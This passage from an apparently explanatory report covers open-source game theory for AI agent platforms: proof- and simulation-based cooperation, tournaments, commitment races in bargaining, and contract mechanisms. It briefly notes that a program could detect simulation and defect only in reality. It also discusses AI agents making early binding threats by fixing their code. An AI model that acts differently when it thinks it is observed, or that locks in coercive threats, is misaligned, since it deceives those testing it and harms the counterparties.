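It does require the other program to behave the same way in a simulation as in the real interaction. A program that could tell the difference would cooperate when simulated, defect in reality and earn 4. Duclaux and colleagues found that testing agents before dealing with them has the same weakness.

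### Which programs cooperate with each other

*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) proves that if one owner submits a proof-based program and another submits a simulation-based one, the two programs cooperate, unlike versions A and B of the copy-checker. Suppose there is a proof that the simulation-based program will cooperate. Then the proof-based program cooperates. The simulation-based program either cooperates at once or copies the proof-based program's move, so it cooperates too. A proof that the simulation-based program cooperates would therefore make it cooperate, and by Löb's theorem such a proof exists.

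Barasz and colleagues' more demanding "prudent" program is an exception. The basic proof-based program cooperates even with a program that always cooperates, which earns its owner 3 when defecting would earn 4. The prudent program avoids this by also requiring proof that the other program would defect against one that always defects. It still cooperates with its own copies and with the basic proof-based program. But the simulation-based program cooperates with everyone at least 5% of the time, so a prudent program that requires proof of certain defection finds none and defects against it. If the prudent program instead accepts a 95% chance of defection, the two cooperate.

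Each cell in the table shows the payoff to the row program's owner against the column program. The simulation-based program has a 5% exit probability, and the prudent program requires certainty.

| | Copy-checker A | Copy-checker B | Proof-based | Prudent | Simulation-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy-checker A | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.15 |
| Copy-checker B | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1.15 |
| Proof-based | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
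| Prudent | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1.15 |
| Simulation-based | 0.95 | 0.95 | 3 | 0.95 | 3 |

Oesterheld's result is reassuring because the programs use very different methods and weren't designed to match. But it concerns only the Prisoner's Dilemma, where "cooperate" means the same thing to both owners. In the earlier example of two charitable funds with different budgets, one fund wanted equal gifts and the other wanted equal results. If each fund submits a program that cooperates only on that fund's terms, each program will correctly predict, by proof or simulation, that the other will reject those terms, but the funds will still disagree.

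### Simulation with more than two players

The simulation-based program is hard to extend to three players. If each program runs both of the others 95% of the time, every run starts 1.9 new ones on average, and the number of runs can grow without limit. Simulating only one of the other two, picked at random, limits the number of runs, but if that player defects, the simulation doesn't show whether it started the defection or was punishing the third player.

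In the solution from Cooper and colleagues, each program first draws a random number of rounds to simulate. It then runs all the programs for each earlier round, passing on fewer rounds each time, so the process has to end. The program can also check the whole simulated history to find which program defected first. Many of these runs are duplicates, and storing their results keeps the expected running time finite when the exit probability is small, where it would otherwise be infinite.

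If these programs share a source of random numbers, they can sustain any mixture of outcomes that gives every player more than their minmax payoff. They can't sustain some of these mixtures when each program has only its own random numbers.

Cooper and colleagues illustrate this with three pirates who have 30 gold pieces. If all three cooperate, each gets 10. If any defect, the first two defectors, in a fixed order, get 14 each and everyone else gets nothing. A pirate can also hire a lawyer. If at least two do, all three pirates get 9, whatever the third does. Two lawyers would therefore be enough to deter a defector, if both appear at the right time.

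Suppose the first pirate's program defects three quarters of the time, using a single random draw that stays the same throughout a simulation. The other two programs simulate it with their own random numbers. Each simulation shows a defection three quarters of the time, independently of the other simulation and of whether the first pirate really defects, so both programs hire lawyers only 9/16 of the time. The first pirate averages 10.75, more than the 10 from cooperating, so the equal split is not stable. It is still not stable if the others respond to a defection by defecting themselves, because the first pirate then averages about 10.66.

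If the programs shared random numbers, the other two would detect the defection in the same cases and could punish it together. A random draw that no player controls also extended what Tennenholtz's programs could achieve in the fight-or-relinquish game. A platform that lets agents simulate each other should therefore provide shared random numbers that no agent controls, particularly if three or more agents will interact.

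### A generous rule that leads to defection

A designer who wants to encourage trust might reverse the proof-based rule and write a program that cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other program will defect. This program never defects against a cooperator, and it seems more likely to achieve mutual cooperation than one that defects by default.

Critch and colleagues proved that when two copies of the generous program meet and both can search long enough, both defect. A proof that both defect would make both defect, so, again by Löb's theorem, such a proof exists, and both programs find it. If the search limit is too short for any proof, both cooperate, so giving these programs more time to analyse each other can turn cooperation into defection.

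Critch and colleagues apply this to institutions that cooperate mainly because they don't understand each other, but would defect if they could confidently predict that the other side would. These institutions may start defecting when they open themselves to inspection, so they should first switch to cooperating only once they can confirm that the other side will. Likewise, if agents on a platform currently cooperate because they have no evidence against each other, their designers should change that rule before the platform lets them read each other's code.

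In 2026, Duclaux and colleagues answered the open question of what happens when the generous program meets the proof-based one. They call the proof-based program DupocBot ("defect unless proof of cooperation") and the generous one CupodBot ("cooperate unless proof of defection"). If both have the same search limit, whatever it is, DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates, so DupocBot's owner gets 4 and CupodBot's owner gets 0.

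Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" everywhere in one program gives the other. Duclaux and colleagues chose a proof system whose axioms treat the two words symmetrically, so swapping them in a valid proof gives another valid proof of the same length. The programs' proof searches must therefore either both succeed or both fail. If both succeeded, DupocBot would have a proof that CupodBot cooperates, but CupodBot would defect because of its own proof. That is impossible if the system proves only true statements, so both searches fail and each program takes its default action.

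The result depends on this symmetry, which Critch and colleagues could not assume for proof systems in general. Duclaux and colleagues also checked their proof with Lean, a programming language in which a computer verifies every step. Neither designer in this example set out to exploit the other, and both could have wanted mutual cooperation. Both programs reach a definite, predictable result, but one owner still ends up with nothing because the designers chose different defaults.

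Experts can also misjudge much simpler cases. Critch and colleagues describe a program that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, the other will defect". As an easy exercise, they ask what happens when it plays a program that always cooperates, and they answer that both cooperate. Duclaux and colleagues showed that the first program defects. In logic, a statement of the form "if I cooperate, ..." is automatically true when the program doesn't cooperate. A proof that the program defects would therefore also prove "if I cooperate, the other will defect", which would make the program defect. Löb's theorem then implies that the program can find such a proof if its search limit is large enough.

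### The 2013 tournament

Researchers wrote the programs above and could prove how those programs would behave. In 2013, members of the forum LessWrong held a tournament in which anyone could enter a program that would receive its opponent's code. The announcement, *Prisoner's Dilemma (with visible source code) Tournament*, included a sample entry that cooperates if and only if its opponent would cooperate with a particular program that always cooperates.

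The sample and the prudent program would defect against each other, even though the sample looks sensible and cooperates with a copy of itself. The prudent program defects against any program that always cooperates, and the sample defects against any program that does this. The sample is also easy to exploit, because an opponent can cooperate with the program that always cooperates and defect against everything else.

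The tournament had 21 entries. According to *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, attempts to analyse the opponent's code failed so badly that the top three programs were ones that ignored it and acted randomly. This was partly luck, because each pair met only once. When a participant reran the tournament 100 times, the three random programs came third, sixth and seventh. However, the top two programs in the rerun had defected against almost every opponent in the original tournament, so the rerun gave no better evidence that programs written by different people cooperate.

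The person who wrote one of those two programs hadn't intended this. The program was supposed to simulate its opponents and copy them, after an extra check meant to filter out opponents that didn't simulate it properly. Its programmer expected many similar entries and a lot of mutual cooperation, but the program defected every time. Another entrant's program crashed whenever it simulated an opponent that itself ran code.

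The tournament is weak evidence about how well today's designers would do, because the entrants were hobbyists working in an unfamiliar programming language, five years before Oesterheld published the random exit. A successor tournament made simulation easier by building a safe version of it into the language. But the failures came from ordinary mistakes and wrong guesses about what others would submit. Testing a program against a copy of itself might have exposed some of the mistakes, such as the one that caused the crashes, but not the wrong guesses.

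Filan took part in a later tournament where many entrants wrote programs that cooperated with any program whose text contained a phrase that, by itself, would mean "I will cooperate with you". This version of the secret handshake helps programs by different authors recognise each other, but it has the same weakness in a game played only once, because anyone can include the phrase and then defect.

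### Test programs against each other

No existing theorem lets a designer predict whether a new program will cooperate with programs written by other people. Oesterheld told Filan that researchers have an intuitive idea of robustness but usually don't define it formally. It isn't clear, for example, how severely a program should punish another for defecting 5% more often. The practical alternative is to collect programs from designers who haven't consulted each other, run every program against every other, and compare the results with *self-play*, in which each program plays against a copy of itself.

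In self-play, all five programs in the earlier table look perfect, because each gets 3 against its own copy. Against the other four, they average only 1.42. The proof-based program does best with an average of 2, while the copy-checkers get 1.04, barely more than they would by always defecting without code reading. Adding CupodBot would also reveal a program that leaves its owner with 0.

People on the same team probably share habits that make their programs more compatible than strangers' programs would be, so the choice of programs can affect the results. Letting one person submit several programs can also distort them. In the tournament that Filan entered, participants could submit three programs and bet on the winner. Filan realised afterwards that the best plan was to write two programs that cooperated with the third and defected against everyone else. The 2013 tournament showed that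 programs that act randomly need to meet many times. Programs that search for proofs need testing with several search limits, because a different limit can reverse what they do.

If two programs do badly together, the designer can find out why by rewriting one of them without changing what it does, for example by renaming its variables, and running the new version against the original. If the two versions defect against each other, the program is sensitive to irrelevant details, and a proof or a simulation may solve the problem. If they cooperate, the difficulty probably lies in what the two original programs are designed to achieve.

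*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* is an example of the second kind. It paired nine strategies written in plain English. For each pairing, a language model worked out whether one strategy, given the other's text, would share a sum equally or take all of it. Eight of the nine shared with their own copies, but when those eight were paired with each other, 10 of the 56 decisions were to take everything.

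Eight of those ten decisions came from two strategies that try to protect cooperation in opposite ways. One refuses to share with strategies that are too generous to those who take, including any that share with everyone. The other treats each strategy the way that strategy would treat someone who shares with everyone. When the two meet, each takes from the other because each punishes behavior that the other's rules require. Both read the other's text correctly, so better code reading would not help.

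## Check what happens when players can commit early

So far, the players have chosen their programs or devices at the same time. On a real platform, one owner may finish first and show the other a program that can no longer be changed. Suppose two agents must divide 1 between them, and the first owner submits a program that refuses anything below 0.8, regardless of the other program's code. The second owner's best response is to accept 0.2. If the second owner submits a similar program before seeing the first, both get nothing.

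### The advantage of being bound first

*An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) argued that a bargainer can gain by visibly giving up the freedom to compromise. In one of its examples, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, and the seller knows it. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party and will forfeit $5,000 if they pay more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost the buyer more than $21,000, so the buyer would walk away. A seller who would rather sell at $16,000 than not at all has to accept that price.

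The bet works only if the seller can see it and nobody can cancel it. Schelling points out that the seller could offer the third party a small sum to release the buyer from the bet, and threaten to sell at $16,000 otherwise, which would leave the third party with nothing. If a platform's operator can unlock a program, the other owner has the same reason to make the operator an offer.

Sending an agent to bargain is another way to commit, provided the other side can see the agent's instructions and they are hard to change before time runs out. An owner can commit this way with an AI agent by fixing its instructions and going offline.

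Schelling imagines a society in which everyone treats the words "cross my heart" as absolutely binding. Whoever first attaches them to an offer wins. But if people bargain by letter, an offer binds its sender on signing, and the other side learns of it only when the letter arrives. By then the other side may have signed an offer too, and neither can back down. Someone known to be unable to receive letters has an advantage, because no letter can deter them from signing. A program that ignores the other program's text has the same advantage, if the other program's owner knows this in time.

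### When both players try

Suppose two players split a total of 1 equally unless someone commits. Before they talk, each can try to commit to accepting no less than 0.8. Each attempt succeeds with probability *q*, independently of the other, and neither player sees the other's attempt in time to react. If one attempt succeeds, that player gets 0.8 and the other gets 0.2. If both succeed, the talks fail and both get nothing.

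An attempt makes a difference only when it succeeds. It then raises the player's payoff from 0.5 to 0.8 if the other player isn't committed, and lowers it from 0.2 to 0 if the other is. Against a player who doesn't try, an attempt can therefore only help. Against a player who does, it is worthwhile if

0.3(1 − *q*) > 0.2*q*,

which means that *q* is below 0.6. Below that threshold, trying is strictly dominant: it is better whatever the other player does.

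When both try, each expects (1 − *q*²)/2, which is always less than the 0.5 they would get if neither tried. With *q* = 0.5, the payoffs are:

| | Other tries | Other doesn't try |
|---|---|---|
| Try | 0.375, 0.375 | 0.65, 0.35 |
| Don't try | 0.35, 0.65 | 0.5, 0.5 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Both players try to commit, the talks fail 25% of the time, and each player has an expected payoff of 0.375 instead of 0.5. A less reliable method does less damage. With *q* = 0.1, both players still try to commit, but the talks fail only 1% of the time.

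When *q* is above 0.6, the game becomes Chicken, because a player's best reply to the other's attempt to commit is to hold back. With *q* = 0.9, there is an equilibrium in which only one player tries. That player expects 0.77, the other expects 0.23, and the talks never fail. But each player would like to be the one who tries, and if nothing settles which one it will be, they may end up in the equilibrium where each tries with probability 0.6/*q*. Each then succeeds in committing 60% of the time, so for any *q* above 0.6, the talks fail 36% of the time and each player averages 0.32.

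### What the formal models assume

Vincent Crawford gave Schelling's idea its first formal treatment in 1982. In Crawford's model, two bargainers announce demands without knowing the penalty they would face for backing down. If the demands clash, each privately learns its own penalty and decides whether to concede. Dutta (2011), in *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment*, analyses a close variant in which the penalty is either zero or, with probability *q*, more than the whole amount at stake, which leaves the bargainer unable to concede. When *q* is below one half, every equilibrium carries some risk that the two fail to agree.

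To see where the one half comes from, suppose both players demand exactly half. A player who instead demands everything and gets stuck with that demand gains 0.5 if the other can concede and loses 0.5 if the other can't. So the even split holds only if the other player's probability of being stuck is at least one half. Even then, Dutta finds other equilibria in which talks fail with probability *q*².

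Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen reached a bleaker result in 2008. In their model, trying to commit has a small cost, and each attempt succeeds with a fixed probability. In the only equilibrium, both players try to commit to taking everything. *Commitment Tactics in Bargaining Under Complete Information* (Miettinen 2022, in a handbook edited by Karagözoğlu and Hyndman) explains why these assumptions rule out agreement on reasonable terms. If the other player commits to half, a player who stays flexible gets half anyway and saves the cost of committing. Modest commitments are therefore never worth the cost, which leaves only aggressive ones.

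The threshold of 0.6 disappears in that model because a player who faces a demand for everything gets nothing by conceding and so loses nothing in a clash. With *q* = 0.9, the talks fail 81% of the time and each player expects 0.095. In the 0.8 example, each player still has 0.2 to lose, so holding back is worthwhile when commitments are reliable.

Dutta shows that the result depends on the fixed probability of success. In another version of the model, the cost of backing down can take any value in a range, and both players learn the two costs almost exactly before deciding whether to concede. Demanding more then gives the opponent less reason to concede, which makes a clash more likely. Demanding everything is never an equilibrium. If high costs are likely enough, it is an equilibrium for each player to demand half, and no equilibrium ends in failure.

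A designer should find out whether owners can change or override their agents after a clash. If nobody can change a submitted program, its demand doesn't affect whether it backs down, as in Ellingsen and Miettinen's model. If owners can override their agents but doing so damages their reputation somewhat, Dutta's assumptions fit better.

Clashes also do less damage when they don't end the talks. In *Tough negotiations* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2014), commitments wear off at random. The bargainers start with incompatible demands but reach an agreement once one commitment lapses, and the terms are more equal if commitments lapse faster. In *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* (Dutta, 2023), players who have refused to concede can make new demands in the next round. They agree immediately if they never stick to a plan that both would want to renegotiate. In some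 other equilibria, they start with extreme demands and soften them over time.

With three or more players, the voting rule affects whether early commitment leads to inefficient outcomes. In *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining*, Miettinen and Vanberg consider players who can declare in advance that they will reject any proposal giving them less than a chosen amount. If everyone has to agree, there is always an inefficient equilibrium, and efficient ones exist only if there are few enough players and the declarations are likely enough to bind. If a majority is enough, every equilibrium is efficient. Under majority rule, a player who demands too much risks being left out of the deal.

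People who can commit don't always demand as much as the models predict. Chlaß and Miettinen (2025), in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, had one player propose a division of 12 euros and the other choose the smallest share they would accept. If they failed to agree, the proposer got 2 euros and the responder got nothing. When only responders could commit, theory predicted they would insist on 10 euros, but they committed to roughly half. When both sides could commit, both again chose about half. In the late rounds, almost no deals failed in either version, while failures remained common among players who couldn't commit.

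This is encouraging, but the commitments in the experiment always took effect, so it didn't test the uncertainty that Ellingsen and Miettinen's result depends on. The participants were also human and seemed to care about equal opportunity, and half was an obvious amount to ask for. Agents that only maximise their owners' payoffs might behave differently.

### Committing before thinking

The models assume that players know what they are committing to. *The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) argues that competing to commit first can push AI systems into binding themselves before they have thought enough. The argument concerns agents that choose actions purely for their expected consequences and ignore how the situation arose. Such an agent makes a threat whenever it expects the other side to give in. It also gives in to any credible threat, unless it has a reputation to protect.

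When two of these agents meet, the one that commits first gets its way. "First" refers to the order in which the agents learn things, not to clock time. An agent that binds itself without knowing about the other's commitments can't be influenced by them, even if the other made them years before. Learning more is therefore risky, because the agent may discover a commitment it will have to give in to. Both agents would be better off if both thought longer, but each gains by committing sooner.

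Code reading can create the same incentive between two simple programs. A program that reads its opponent's code and chooses the best reply gets 0.2 against one that always demands 0.8. An owner who expects to face the best-replying program should submit the one that always demands 0.8, which doesn't have to analyse anything. If both owners submit that program, they both get nothing.

Kokotajlo describes how two agents that only want to defend themselves could still end up fighting. Each resolves to punish anyone who demands more than a fair share, but they define fairness differently. One uses the *Nash bargaining solution*, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the *Kalai–Smorodinsky solution*, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained.

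The two solutions can differ even in a simple problem. Suppose agents A and B share 100 hours of computing time, and B can use at most 60 of them. The Nash solution gives them 50 hours each, because an equal split maximizes the product of their hours. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives A 62.5 hours and B 37.5, so each gets 62.5% of the most it could use. If A has committed to the second solution and B to the first, their demands add up to 112.5 hours. Because this is 12.5 hours more than they have, they lose all 100, and each regards the other as the aggressor.

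Human bargainers also fail to agree for this reason, even without binding commitments. Crawford (2013), in *Behavioural Economics*, reviews experiments by Alvin Roth and colleagues in which pairs divided 100 lottery tickets. Each ticket gave a 1% chance of a prize, typically $5 for one player and $20 for the other. The players could split the tickets evenly, or give 80 to the player with the smaller prize so that each would win $4 on average. They could exchange messages until a deadline, but 8% to 33% of pairs failed to agree. Failures were most common when both players knew enough to apply more than one idea of fairness, or when they weren't sure what the other knew.

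Kokotajlo argues that the race rewards agents for committing early, when they know less than they will later, so even a capable agent might fail to foresee such a disaster and commit to something more sensible. One objection is that brutal threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people. Kokotajlo answers that an AI system could make a lasting commitment just by changing its code, and that concern for reputation may restrain it less than it restrains people. Kokotajlo presents the argument as a worry that deserves more thought, not as a prediction that disastrous commitments will be the normal outcome.

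### Ways to avoid the race

One way to avoid this problem is to make commitments that can change in response to later information. In Chicken, a driver could commit to going straight unless the other driver has already committed to doing so. In the computing example, A could commit to 62.5 hours but agree to reconsider if it learns that B is using another reasonable definition of fairness. The conditional devices of Kalai and colleagues also respond to the other side's choice, but in their model both sides choose at the same time, so neither can see the other's device first and exploit it.

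If B reads A's program before choosing its own, B can pick, from the definitions of fairness that A would accept, the one that gives B the most hours. Schelling similarly argued that a threat is less credible when the threatened side can see a loophole in it. A also still has to do some of the thinking before it commits, because it has to decide which definitions count as reasonable.

Another response is to avoid rewarding commitments made to exploit others. Suppose a player can irrevocably demand 0.8 of the total, and both players get nothing if the opponent refuses. If the opponent accepts with probability *p*, the demand earns 0.8*p* on average, which is less than the 0.5 from an equal split whenever *p* is below 62.5%. The opponent can therefore discourage the demand without refusing it every time. For example, a program that accepts 60% of the time gives the committed player an average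 of 0.48. The program itself averages only 0.12, compared with 0.2 if it always gave in, but others have no reason to make the demand.

This works only if the other player knows about the policy early enough. According to Schelling, obstinacy must be shown before the other side commits, because it can't prevent a threat that has already been made. The policy therefore doesn't deter a player who committed without checking for it. The policy is also a commitment itself, and it needs a definition of fairness. If A and B each refuse everything that violates their own definition, they can end up in the same fight that Kokotajlo describes.

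Refusing only some of the time makes that fight less costly. If A demands 62.5 hours and B thinks 50 is fair, B can accept slightly less than 80% of the time. A then averages just under 50 hours and gains nothing from the disagreement, while the talks fail about 20% of the time instead of always. (Safe Pareto improvements, which make both players no worse off however the original interaction would have gone, could reduce the cost of a failure instead of its probability.)

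A platform could also make everyone wait before a commitment binds. Under a "boomerang" protocol, each commitment stays tentative for a fixed period after it is published. Before the period ends, the player who made it submits a sealed decision to keep or withdraw it. The player who published second can make their decision depend on the first player's, but the first player can't make theirs depend on the second's. If two drivers in Chicken both throw out their steering wheels, the second to do so can decide to take theirs back unless the first driver does.

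The waiting period deals with a problem that Schelling identified. After two commitments clash, both sides want to undo them, but each wants the other to back down. The protocol resolves this by favouring whoever published first. Decisions about withdrawing have to stay sealed because players would otherwise race to prove that they had decided not to withdraw.

There are several objections to this protocol:

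- Players still gain by publishing first, so one race remains, although the loser now has time to avoid a crash.
- The protocol doesn't bind anyone who commits somewhere else, for example by running a fixed program on their own computers.
- A player who published second may keep a clashing commitment anyway, to build a reputation for toughness that pays off in later deals.
- A player could hand the sealed decision to a trusted agent and announce that it can't be changed, which would defeat the purpose of sealing it.

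### Does transparency help?

*Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* points out that transparency can strengthen both agreements and threats. A player who can't tell a real commitment from a bluff has no reason to accept 0.2, so the other player gains nothing from a commitment that can't be verified. But transparency can also prevent clashes if a player sees the other's commitment before making their own.

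The 0.8 example shows how much timing matters. Let *q* = 0.5 again, but now the players can commit to any share up to 0.8, at a tiny cost. If the second player sees what share the first is trying to commit to, but not whether the attempt will succeed, the first does best by asking for slightly less than 0.7. If the second player tried for 0.8 in reply, a successful attempt would gain 0.3 half the time and lose slightly more than 0.3 the other half, so the second player doesn't try, and the talks never fail.

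| What the players can see | Chance of failure | First player expects | Second player expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither can verify a commitment | 0% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Both see commitments only after trying to commit | 25% | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| The second player sees the first's attempt before deciding | 0% | about 0.6 | about 0.4 |

Miettinen describes two papers, by Li and by Chung and Wood, that found the same effect in Ellingsen and Miettinen's model. The first player moderates its demand so that the second has too much to lose by making an incompatible one. This works only if the second player sees the exact size of the demand. If it sees the demand with some error and expects 0.7, it will dismiss a reading of 0.8 as a mistake. The first player can then safely ask for 0.8, so the moderate demand is no longer an equilibrium. An agent can easily read an exact number in a short program,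 but it may get a demand wrong if it has to infer it from another agent's long written instructions.

Greater visibility also gives players a reason to compete to go first. In the example, the first player's expected payoff is about 0.2 higher than the second's, so the second would give up to that much of its payoff to trade places. An owner could go first by submitting a program before testing it properly.

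*Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* gives reasons to doubt that AI systems will easily verify each other's commitments. Systems produced by large-scale training may be as opaque to each other as people are. Even if one system could inspect another completely, the other might already have made arrangements elsewhere that would change the result. This would make threats and promises harder to believe.

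Opacity is less of an obstacle if the commitment doesn't depend on the agent's reasoning. The same post considers simple automatic mechanisms, separate from the agent, whose behaviour outsiders can easily predict. For example, a few lines of code could reject every offer below 0.8, even if a language model handled the rest of the negotiation. This rule is easier to write and verify than one that recognises a fair offer, so owners may be able to make credible threats before equally credible promises to be fair.

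## Restrict the tool, or add a way to agree

A designer who worries about such threats can keep code reading but have the platform refuse some programs. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with the extra action H, which hurts both players, refusing every program that can play H raises each owner's minmax payoff from 0 to 1. This eliminates the equilibrium in which both owners got 0.44 and the lopsided one in which the second owner got 0.05. Mutual cooperation remains an equilibrium because the threat to defect is enough to support it.

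### Permitting fewer devices

Kalai and colleagues construct devices that can reach every individually rational payoff, but they suggest that a smaller set that reaches only efficient outcomes, or only fair ones, may be better. For example, in the Prisoner's Dilemma with three contracts, owners who chose among all three at random averaged 1.52. If the platform offers only the equal contract, signing it is the safe choice, and both owners get 3.

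This works only if somebody decides what is fair. A platform could end the disagreement between the two charitable funds with different budgets by permitting only equal gifts or only equal results. But the platform's operator would then be choosing between these rules for the funds, and the choice is worth 10,000 units to the poorer fund.

In an example from Kalai and colleagues, a newspaper has this power over shops. It prints only advertisements that lead to a definite price, so it rejects one that promises to undercut any competitor by $50. It could also reject promises to match competitors' prices, which would protect shoppers from paying the monopoly price. But the shops are the newspaper's customers, and a platform may likewise depend on the owners of the agents it is supposed to restrain.

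### Contracts that need acceptance

A platform can also restrict how commitments take effect, rather than which ones are allowed. In Jackson and Wilkie's example, two people get 2 each if both contribute and 0 if neither does, but one of them can get 2.9 by promising payments that lead the other to contribute alone. Those promises take effect without the other person's consent. Suppose instead that the first person proposes a contract that takes effect only if the second accepts. The first can propose that both contribute, that the second pay the first 1.9, and that anyone who fails to contribute pay a heavy penalty. The first then gets 3.9 and the second gets 0.1, which is better than the 0 from refusing. An inefficient contract would leave less to divide, so the first person has no reason to propose one.

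Haupt, Christoffersen and colleagues (2024), in *Formal contracts mitigate social dilemmas in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, studied agents that interact over many steps and can voluntarily agree to binding transfers. They proved that if the agents can observe the whole situation and the set of contracts is rich enough, every subgame-perfect equilibrium leads to socially optimal behaviour. (An equilibrium is *subgame-perfect* if each player's plan is also a best reply at every later stage, which rules out empty threats such as refusing a contract worth accepting.) This result is stronger than the commitment folk theorem, which guarantees only that some equilibrium is good.

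Haupt and colleagues also proved that richer sets of contracts lead to higher welfare. In the three-contract example, though, extra contracts made both owners worse off, because the owners signed simultaneously and often chose different contracts. If the first owner instead proposes one of the three and the second then accepts or refuses, the first proposes the contract that favours it. The second accepts because it gets 2 instead of 1, and the average payoff is 2.67. The average is still below 3 because these contracts fix actions and don't allow payments. With payments, the first owner would propose mutual cooperation and charge the second for it.

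Haupt and colleagues tested the method on learning agents in single-move games and in simulations of traffic, pollution and shared resources. The agents had difficulty exploring the possible contracts, so the researchers developed a training method to help them.

The person who proposes the contract can take nearly all the gain, as in the 3.9 to 0.1 split, and somebody has to check what each player did and collect the penalties. The result also assumes that nobody can commit beforehand to refusing a contract. If the other person could bind themselves to reject any contract worth less than 3.9 to them, the proposer would have to settle for 0.1, so both would have a reason to commit first.

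### Payments in small steps

Geffner and colleagues let players make promises without anyone's acceptance, but cap how much they can promise at a time. Their example is this game:

| | Other plays A | Other plays B |
|---|---|---|
| Play A | 0, 0 | −2, −2 |
| Play B | −2, −2 | 10, −3 |

The total payoff is highest, at 7, when both play B. But the column player always does better by playing A, so both play A and get 0. If the row player could make one promise of any size, it would offer the column player just enough to make B worth playing. That payment is 1, which leaves the column player with −2, less than the 0 it had before.

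Under the protocol of Geffner and colleagues, players make promises in rounds, and here they can promise at most 1 per round. After each round, any player can end the promising, and everyone then plays the game with the promises made so far. In one equilibrium, the row player promises in each of six rounds to pay the column player 1 if both play B. Together, these promises move the payoffs when both play B from 10, −3 to 4, 3. If the row player skips a promise, the column player ends the promising, and both play A and get 0. The cap makes this threat credible because a player who leaves the equilibrium at A loses 2, and one round of promises is too small to make leaving worthwhile.

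Geffner and colleagues prove that this works in any finite game, apart from some degenerate cases. If some division of the highest possible total payoff would leave every player better off than an equilibrium of the base game, the protocol has an equilibrium that produces that division. Unlike the result of Haupt and colleagues, this doesn't guarantee that every equilibrium is good. In the example, the players could divide the 7 in many ways, and each wants the larger share. Geffner and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest a default division for when the players have no explicit agreement, such as equal shares of the gain or shares proportional to what the players had before. Those two defaults differ whenever the players started with different amounts, so the choice of default favours some players over others.

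Under the protocol, any player can stop after the first small round, so no new equilibrium can be much worse than one that existed before.

A simpler protocol would let the players promise any amounts and then let any player cancel all the promises. Geffner and colleagues consider this unrealistic because players would need the power to nullify each other's binding contracts. It may be realistic on a platform that records the promises, since the operator could keep them provisional until everyone confirms.

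### Offers to contribute if others do

Conditional contribution mechanisms are designed for groups that share the benefits of each member's contributions. Reischmann and Oechssler (2018) analysed a simple version, in which each person states how many people in total must contribute before they will too. *Solving Dilemma Games with Evolving Conditional Commitments* (Oechssler, 2026) describes a version in which each player makes two offers of the form "I will contribute this much if the others contribute at least that much". The mechanism looks for a set of contributions that fits at least one offer from every player. If it finds several, it picks one at random, and if it finds none, everyone falls back on an inefficient equilibrium of the base game. It then reports the chosen contributions, and the group plays again.

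To see why players need two offers, suppose three players have one unit each, and each unit contributed gives every player 0.5. If nobody contributes, each gets 1. If everyone contributes half a unit, each gets 1.25, and if everyone contributes a full unit, each gets 1.5. Suppose they have reached the half-unit stage and one player wants to move up. With a single offer, that player has two bad options:

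- Offer a full unit if the others contribute two. The others are still offering half a unit each, so no set of contributions fits, and everyone drops to 1.
- Offer a full unit if the others contribute one. The others accept this and keep contributing half a unit each, and the generous player drops to 1.

A player who can make two offers can repeat the half-unit offer and add "a full unit if the others contribute two". If the others don't respond, nothing changes. If they all add the same offer, the mechanism may select full contributions, and nobody has a reason to return to the half-unit offer alone.

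Oechssler proves that cautious players always end up at an efficient outcome if the game is repeated. Cautious players only make offers that don't lower their payoff if the others repeat their last offers, and that can't leave them worse off if the others change theirs. When the players use the mechanism only once, it has many equilibria, including the bad one.

An efficient outcome can still be very unequal. If two players contribute a full unit and the third contributes a tenth of one, the first two get 1.05 each and the third gets 1.95. Under the mechanism, the players could stay there permanently, because any change would hurt somebody. Outsiders, such as consumers, can lose too. Oechssler notes that the mechanism can solve the dilemma of competition between firms, if we ignore consumers. In that dilemma, a firm contributes by keeping its output low or its price high.

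*The conditional contribution mechanism for repeated public goods* (Oechssler, Reischmann and Sofianos, 2022) reports a laboratory experiment in which almost 80% of outcomes were efficient when participants using the mechanism had complete information. They also contributed significantly more than people who simply chose how much to give. But with incomplete information, voluntary giving did equally well, which is less encouraging for a platform whose agents keep their owners' valuations private. Participants who could make only one offer contributed less in the early rounds but caught up later, so the second offer seems to matter less in practice than in theory.

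The mechanism has also worked in groups of 15, according to Oechssler, and in a fundraiser for Ukraine. Each participant in the fundraiser promised to give X euros if at least X people promised at least X euros, and together they raised more than €60,000.

Each player's own offer must be binding, for example through a national law or a refundable deposit, but no central authority has to enforce an agreement among the players. Somebody also has to set up the mechanism. In experiments by Detemple and Kosfeld (2025), groups could form institutions that changed the rules of the game, for example through sanctions or enforced commitments to cooperate. They almost never succeeded when the group had eight or twelve people instead of four. A platform that supplies a ready-made mechanism avoids this obstacle but gives its operator more control.

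### Talking first

Players can also try to agree on an outcome by talking before they act. Economists call this *cheap talk* if what players say isn't binding and doesn't directly change their payoffs. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it shouldn't affect players who care only about their own payoffs, since a player who has promised to cooperate still gains by defecting. But people do respond to it. The meta-analysis *Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (2009) combined 45 estimates and found that communication raised cooperation by about one standard deviation. This may be partly because people dislike breaking their word, which a designer can't assume of an agent that only maximises its owner's payoff.

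Talk is more useful when the players face several equilibria and want to settle on the same one. But wanting the same equilibrium isn't always enough. Oechssler gives a version of Stag Hunt that illustrates an objection by Robert Aumann:

| | Other hunts stag | Other hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Hunt stag | 8, 8 | 0, 6 |
| Hunt hare | 6, 0 | 4, 4 |

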